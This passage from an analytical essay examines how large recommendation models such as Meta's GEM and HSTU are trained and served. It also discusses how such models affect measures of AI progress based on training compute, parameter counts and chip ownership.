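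There is less evidence that HSTU's particular layers are needed. In the team's small-scale comparison, HSTU beat an improved transformer by 0.0008 on engagement, below their threshold for significance, and by 0.0017 on consumption. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) found no clear advantage for HSTU over a standard transformer, even though the HSTU model had about 1.5 times as many parameters. The ordered history probably accounts for more of the gain than the design of the layers.

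Later versions also needed less arithmetic for a history of the same length. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a redesign that improved accuracy and, for a history of 16,384 events, cut inference from 4.69 trillion FLOPs to 0.44 trillion and training from 1.58 trillion to 0.64 trillion.

### GEM, an ads model trained like a language model

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), launched in 2025, combines a person's activity history with ordinary features such as location. It has trillions of parameters in embedding tables and billions elsewhere. In November 2025, Meta reported that a new training system had raised GEM's effective training FLOPs 23-fold, with 16 times as many GPUs and 1.43 times the model FLOPs utilization. Most of the increase therefore came from adding GPUs.

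By August 2026, GEM was training on several thousand of the latest GPUs at an MFU of 20 to 25%, according to a post on Meta's engineering blog. MFU had doubled, and total training FLOPs had quadrupled in 12 months. If both changes cover the same period, the higher MFU accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of two came from more chips, faster chips or longer training.

GEM takes too much computation to run for every ad request, so Meta uses it to teach hundreds of smaller models, partly by training them to imitate its predictions. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version has 2.5 times the complexity of earlier ones. The paper also credits GEM with an 18.9% improvement in conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) and a 12% improvement in click-through rate. In 2025 Meta reported conversion gains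 of 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. Meta sells the ads, so its claims about these business gains are weaker evidence than the engineering figures.

### Why language-model software did not transfer

Software for training language models is usually built for sequences of equal length. In GEM's data, one person's history may have a few hundred events and another's tens of thousands. Padding the short histories with blanks to match the long ones would waste up to half of the computation. Without padding, some GPUs get more work than others, and those that finish early have to wait. Meta found that the busiest GPU had about 15% more work than the average. It reduced the imbalance by mixing groups of long and short histories in each GPU's batch, which improved efficiency by 4%.

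Fast attention programs are also designed to compare two long sequences. GEM often compares a long list with a short one, which leaves too little work to keep the chip busy. On real data, Meta's attention programs initially ran up to four times slower than on synthetic benchmarks. Some of GEM's layers are so narrow that memory bandwidth limits their speed, and its predictions of clicks and purchases are sensitive to the rounding errors of low-precision arithmetic.

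Meta wrote new attention programs for these cases. One divides a history into blocks of 64 events and compares events only within the same block. For a history of 10,000 events, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 100 million to 640,000, and Meta reports no loss of quality.

Splitting the tables across thousands of GPUs slowed all-to-all communication and made the workload uneven, so Meta divided the GPUs into groups of, for example, 256 and gave each group a full set of tables. These copies took too much memory, so the current version spreads each copy across several groups and reassembles parts of it when needed. Communication programs also occupied GPU processors needed for training, which reduced efficiency by up to 15% until Meta moved much of that work to other hardware.

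Google met similar limits on its own chips. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) reports that TPUs had sped up the matrix arithmetic in Google's ads models, but other bottlenecks remained.

### Serving the larger models

Some large models now answer live requests directly. In March 2026, Meta described its Adaptive Ranking Model, launched on Instagram in late 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, responds in roughly 100 milliseconds, and reaches a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 35%. It processes a person's history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate ad. Meta claims that the model raised conversions by 3% and click-through rate by 5% for targeted users.

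Meta puts the model's complexity at around 10 billion FLOPs per token and compares this with top language models. But a language model does roughly two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, so 10 billion FLOPs corresponds to about 5 billion active parameters, which is small for a language model. The model still uses far more computation than Model F did in 2021, at 5 million FLOPs per example.

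MLPerf's DLRMv3 benchmark, which is based on HSTU, allows a more exact comparison with older designs. MLCommons says that compute per candidate rose 6,500-fold from DLRMv2, from 40 million to 260 billion FLOPs. Its formula for the new figure is

$$2\times 5\times\left(\frac{L^2D}{2}+7LD^2\right)\approx 2.5\times10^{11}$$

with five layers, a history of *L* ≈ 7,000 events and *D* = 512 numbers per event. This is the cost of processing one person's history, which the benchmark does once for about 2,000 candidates. Divided among them, it comes to about 130 million FLOPs each, roughly three times DLRMv2's figure, plus the work on the candidate itself. The 6,500-fold increase therefore greatly overstates the growth in arithmetic per ranked item.

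The balance between arithmetic and lookups has changed much more. The last row of the table below gives the FLOPs per byte read from embedding tables, at two bytes per number. The first two columns are for one candidate and the third is for one shared history.

| | DLRMv1 | DLRMv2 | DLRMv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of embedding tables | 50 GB | 50 GB | 1 TB |
| Rows looked up | 208 | 214 | about 7,000 |
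| FLOPs | 5 million | 40 million | 260 billion |
| FLOPs per byte read from tables | 94 | 730 | 36,000 |

Such a model requires far more GPU arithmetic for each table row fetched, but its tables still take up a terabyte. In MLCommons' unoptimized test on eight H100 GPUs, a request took 60 milliseconds on average, including 26 milliseconds for GPU calculations. Table lookups on the CPU took only 3 milliseconds, but moving data from the CPU to the GPUs took 15.

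### MTIA 300

Meta's newest recommendation chip addresses the communication problem. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026), in *MTIA 300*, describe it as the company's first chip optimized for training recommendation models and write that communication between chips limits this training more than arithmetic does. *HCCL* (2026), which describes the chip's communication software, adds that communication has taken a growing share of training time as models have become more complex.

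MTIA 300 has 12 network connections inside the chip package, with a combined bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, so messages no longer pass through a CPU. Sixteen separate engines handle communication and add up gradients. Krishnamurthy and Bland report that large matrix multiplications slow down by less than 0.5% when communication runs at the same time. Meta made that measurement itself, and it also claims that the chip outperforms general-purpose GPUs at this kind of communication.

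The chip was already training recommendation models in production when Meta announced it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. By then, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of earlier MTIA chips and planned three more to extend the series to generative AI. Meta still trains GEM on GPUs, so its recommendation work now includes both jobs limited mainly by communication and jobs with enough arithmetic to occupy thousands of GPUs.

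## What the recommendation workload means for measuring AI progress by compute

Researchers often use computing power as a proxy for AI progress because it is easier to measure than ability. Some count the arithmetic operations used to train notable models, while others count those models' parameters or the number of AI chips. Recommendation models barely appear in the training figures, inflate the parameter counts, and occupy a large but poorly known share of the chips.

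### Training compute

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI plotted the training compute of 15 systems and found that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing more than elevenfold a year. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. In their data, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, a fourfold increase each year. For a separate group of very large models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months.

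These results depend heavily on which systems are in the sample. In 2021, Lyzhov added seven later models to the OpenAI list and got a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed such disagreements to small samples and to fitting one trend where there were two. They also acknowledged that they had picked their own large-scale group by intuition and justified it with a statistical threshold afterwards.

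*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) lists the rules for a closely related dataset. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, set a record on a relevant benchmark, or was in use somewhere important, such as a major search engine. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the data today, applies similar rules to a database of over 3,700 models. A model that ranks posts for billions of people should easily qualify as in significant use. But Epoch AI can only estimate training compute from what developers publish, and companies publish little about the models they earn revenue from.

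The search methods also favour models other than recommenders. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) aimed to find every model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs. Rahman and colleagues searched benchmark leaderboards, repositories of downloadable models, announcements from the leading labs, and news in 15 languages besides English, using terms such as "chatbot" and "large AI model". An in-house ad-ranking model is unlikely to appear in any of these places. Of the 81 models they confirmed, 69 were language models, five combined vision and language, seven used audio, images or games, and none was a recommender. They wrote that they did not know how many unannounced models they had missed.

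Even for a model on the list, training compute usually covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that companies also spend compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A recommendation model may not have a final run. Mudigere and colleagues describe how Facebook trained a model on historical data, put it into service, and kept training it on the new data it generated. Training compute also excludes inference, which accounted for around 90% of machine-learning compute in an estimate by Patterson and colleagues that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Facebook's four-fifths figure for recommendation was a share of inference, so a list of training runs could not have included it.

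### How much training compute recommenders used

Training a language model could take far more arithmetic than training a recommendation model, as two Facebook models from 2019 show. The recommendation model, the DLRM that Naumov and colleagues tested on the Criteo log, needed about a million FLOPs per prediction. Training typically takes about three times as much arithmetic per example, so one pass through 45 million examples takes roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPs. RoBERTa Large, a language model from Facebook and the University of Washington, took 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs to train on 1,024 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is about 60 million times as much.

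The DLRM in that comparison was a small demonstration. Facebook's production models did far more arithmetic, but still not much by the standards of language models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, passed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs in 2020. The table below shows how long Facebook's 128-GPU system would have taken to reach the same total, at the speeds that Mudigere and colleagues reported in 2021:

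| | Parameters | Trillion FLOPs per second | Time to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 793 billion | 766 | 4 years |
| Model I | 332 billion | 204 | 16 years |
| Model F | 12 trillion | 8.5 | 370 years |

If the published FLOPs per example cover only the prediction part of the training step, the times are about a third as long, but Model F would still need more than a century.

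Leaving out recommendation models did little harm to the record of the largest training runs. Sevilla and colleagues write that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention because they are the most likely to advance the frontier, and the largest published models are a reasonable sample for that purpose. But a chart of training runs is misleading as a history of demand for AI computing. In 2019 it would have shown language and game-playing models far ahead, while most of Facebook's AI servers were ranking posts and ads.

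Recommenders have since become large enough for the omission to matter at lower thresholds. Meta (2026) trains its ads model GEM on several thousand of the latest GPUs, at 20 to 25% of their peak arithmetic rate. Suppose that this means 3,000 chips no faster than an Nvidia H100, which can do about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second:

$$3{,}000\times 9.9\times10^{14}\times 0.20\approx 5.9\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOPs per second}$$

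At that rate, GEM would pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs in two days and reach about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year, or perhaps 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on chips two and a half times as fast. That would put GEM on any list of large-scale models, but well below the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs for xAI's language model Grok 4.

Some laws use such compute thresholds, but the European Union's probably wouldn't cover a very large recommender. The EU's AI Act applies its thresholds to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the criteria for such a model are 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs of compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model that only predicts clicks and purchases can't generate any of these, however much compute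 it uses. A recommender built on top of a general-purpose language model would be harder to classify.

### Parameter counts

Villalobos and colleagues counted the parameters of 238 notable models. Model size doubled about every 39 months until 2018. For 2018 to 2022 they fitted a single trend line, with size doubling about every four months. They attributed the surge in the last two years of that period to language models and recommenders, and found that other kinds of model grew much more slowly.

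Villalobos and colleagues treated Word2Vec, which had about 10 billion parameters in 2014, as an outlier because it stores a vector for each word, and such an embedding has very different characteristics from most other systems. DLRMs are also different in this way, since almost all their parameters are in embedding tables. Villalobos and colleagues also warned that early mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, might be distorting the trend among the largest language models. Recommenders probably need a similar caveat.

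The inconsistency matters less for the paper's main finding, a shortage of models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. That gap is mostly among language models. In the category for everything except language, vision and games, chance alone could explain the gap.

The difference between the two kinds of parameter is easiest to see with two models of equal size. A dense model, one made of fully connected layers, uses every parameter for every input, with one multiplication and one addition each. With 512 million parameters, one prediction takes

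$$2\times 512{,}000{,}000\approx 1.02\times10^{9}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

Facebook's timing model also had 512 million parameters in its embedding tables, but each example used only 51,200 of them, with about one addition for each. The dense model does 20,000 times as much arithmetic per example. The difference grows with model size, because doubling the rows in every table doubles the parameter count but leaves the number of additions the same, whereas doubling the dense model's parameters doubles its arithmetic. A dense model with 12 trillion parameters, the size of Model F, would need about 24 trillion FLOPs per example, while Model F needed 5 million, including its fully connected layers.

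For embedding tables, parameter count can be a poor guide to how much learned information a model stores, as well as to how much arithmetic it does. In *The Trade-offs of Model Size in Large Recommendation Models*, Desai and Shrivastava (2022) compressed the embedding tables of an MLPerf benchmark model 10,000-fold, from about 100 gigabytes to 10 megabytes, and the model reached the same target quality. The original tables held more than 25 billion parameters, while the rest of the model took up only 10 megabytes.

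Their method replaces the table, in which every ID has its own row, with one small pool of learned numbers. A hash function, a fixed rule that scatters IDs across the pool, determines which numbers make up each ID's vector. Different IDs share numbers, so their vectors interfere with each other, but the rest of the model still works as long as the vectors behave approximately as before. Desai and Shrivastava proved that, under certain conditions on the original table, the number of learned values needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows. Going from a million rows to a trillion would then at most double the number of values needed.

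The small model needed 4.5 times as many training steps, but each step was about 4.3 times as fast because the tables no longer had to be stored in distant memory, so total training time rose by only about 4%. Since the fully connected layers did the same work at every step, their training arithmetic must have risen about 4.5-fold. The recommendations were equally good, but whether the model counts as much smaller or larger than the original depends on whether size is measured by parameters or by training compute.

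This result comes from one public dataset, so it doesn't show that Meta could shrink its own tables 10,000-fold. Meta's models have many more features, and Zhai and colleagues found that Meta's DLRMs kept improving up to about 200 billion parameters. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that a recommender with trillions of parameters has ability comparable to a language model's.

### Who uses the chips

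Counting chips avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone publishing the models that run on them. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much of this capacity the largest American AI developers had at the end of 2025. For Google and Meta, the estimates cover only their AI labs and exclude "core business" uses such as ad recommendation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on OpenAI's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of data center power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same result. Google DeepMind had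 about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.64 million.

Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by then, and all chipmakers together had sold about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and operation, which leaves 12 to 16 million in use. The five labs' central estimates add up to 6.1 million, so they had between 38% and 51% of the compute in use.

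That leaves six to ten million H100-equivalents for everything else, and it would be a mistake to assume that most of them run recommenders. Epoch AI's estimates for Meta and Google make it possible to put rough numbers on recommendation's part:

| Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 2.31 | 4.98 |
| In operation | 1.72 | 3.42 |
| Used by the company's AI lab | 0.89 | 1.58 |
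| Cloud customers and other cloud uses | – | 1.1 |
| Other internal uses, including recommendation | 0.83 | 0.7 |

(The last two rows follow from Epoch AI's central estimates of each share. Meta's lab also rented some chips, which the table leaves out.)

The remaining chips for internal use at the two companies total about 1.6 million, or roughly a tenth of the world's operating AI chips. Google's portion is closer to an upper limit on its recommendation use than an estimate, because the same chips also handle search, translation, maps and other services. Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest of the world's chips. It names smaller language-model developers and openly available language models as likely users, and says models for audio, images, biology, robotics and recommendation also use compute. Recommendation's share of the chips at Amazon or ByteDance could change the worldwide estimate.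 At Alibaba, recommendation still accounted for most online inference on one large cluster in 2025.

The split of Meta's computing fleet between its AI lab and recommendation is the most relevant figure here, and one of the least certain. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52%, with a range of 33 to 81%, and calls this estimate "vibe-sy". If the rest goes mostly to recommendation, recommendation could use anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds of the fleet. The estimate is based on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommenders, another firm's estimate that about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 went to its lab, and Meta's own spending forecasts.

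Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Most of its AI spending could still go to generative AI, because capital spending also pays for things other than AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the capital spending is on AI and the core business gets 51% of the total. Generative AI gets the other 49%, which leaves 21% of the total for recommendation and other core AI uses, or 30% of the AI spending.

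The estimate also leaves out MTIA, Meta's own chip, because Meta had relatively few in 2025. Meta used MTIA mainly for ads and recommendations, so including it would raise recommendation's share. Counting CPUs, which ran most of Facebook's inference in 2019, would also raise it.

Recommendation's share of Meta's AI compute is probably much smaller than in 2019, although the 2019 figure measured processor time and the newer one measures peak arithmetic. The amount of compute used for recommendation has not fallen. Epoch AI's central estimates leave about 0.31 million H100-equivalents outside Meta's lab at the end of 2024 and 0.83 million a year later. Most of that increase comes from the growth of Meta's whole fleet, which is better documented than the split between the lab and the rest of the company.

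### Whether recommendation chips are a reserve for other AI

Total chip sales overstate the compute behind chatbots and agents, partly because some of the chips run recommendation systems. But a company could move those chips to general AI if it decided that mattered more, so counting only the chips at today's AI labs would understate what was available. There is a precedent at Meta, where Zuckerberg ordered GPUs with Reels in mind and the company ended up needing the spare ones for generative AI.

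How much computing power Meta could move from recommendation to language models depends on the hardware. GEM trains on the same type of GPU that language models use. Meta found that software tuned for language models did not transfer directly to GEM, but this mainly hinders moving chips into recommendation, since a company moving them to language models can use existing software. Older GPUs are less useful, though measuring in H100-equivalents already accounts for much of the difference. An A100, the chip in Facebook's 2021 system, counts as about a third of an H100. Chips designed around recommendation, such as MTIA 300, would be harder to repurpose for training large language models, and CPUs would be nearly useless for it.

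H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak performance, so they can overstate how much arithmetic recommendation uses. Model A and GEM both fall well short of that peak. A language model that kept the same chips busier would get more arithmetic out of them, so this low utilization makes the GPU reserve look more valuable.

The stronger objection is that moving those chips would put at risk the revenue that pays for new ones. Meta's advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, and the company credits recommendation models with much of its recent growth. Moving the chips would also be a one-time gain. If Meta had given its lab all 0.83 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the lab would have had about 1.8 million, roughly level with OpenAI. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple in 2026, and at that pace OpenAI would add another 0.83 million in a little over four months.

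The reserve could matter more if new chips became the bottleneck. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years, and could then grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Well before that point, they would be competing for capacity that now ranks ads and videos, and its owners would want to be paid at least what those chips earn them today.
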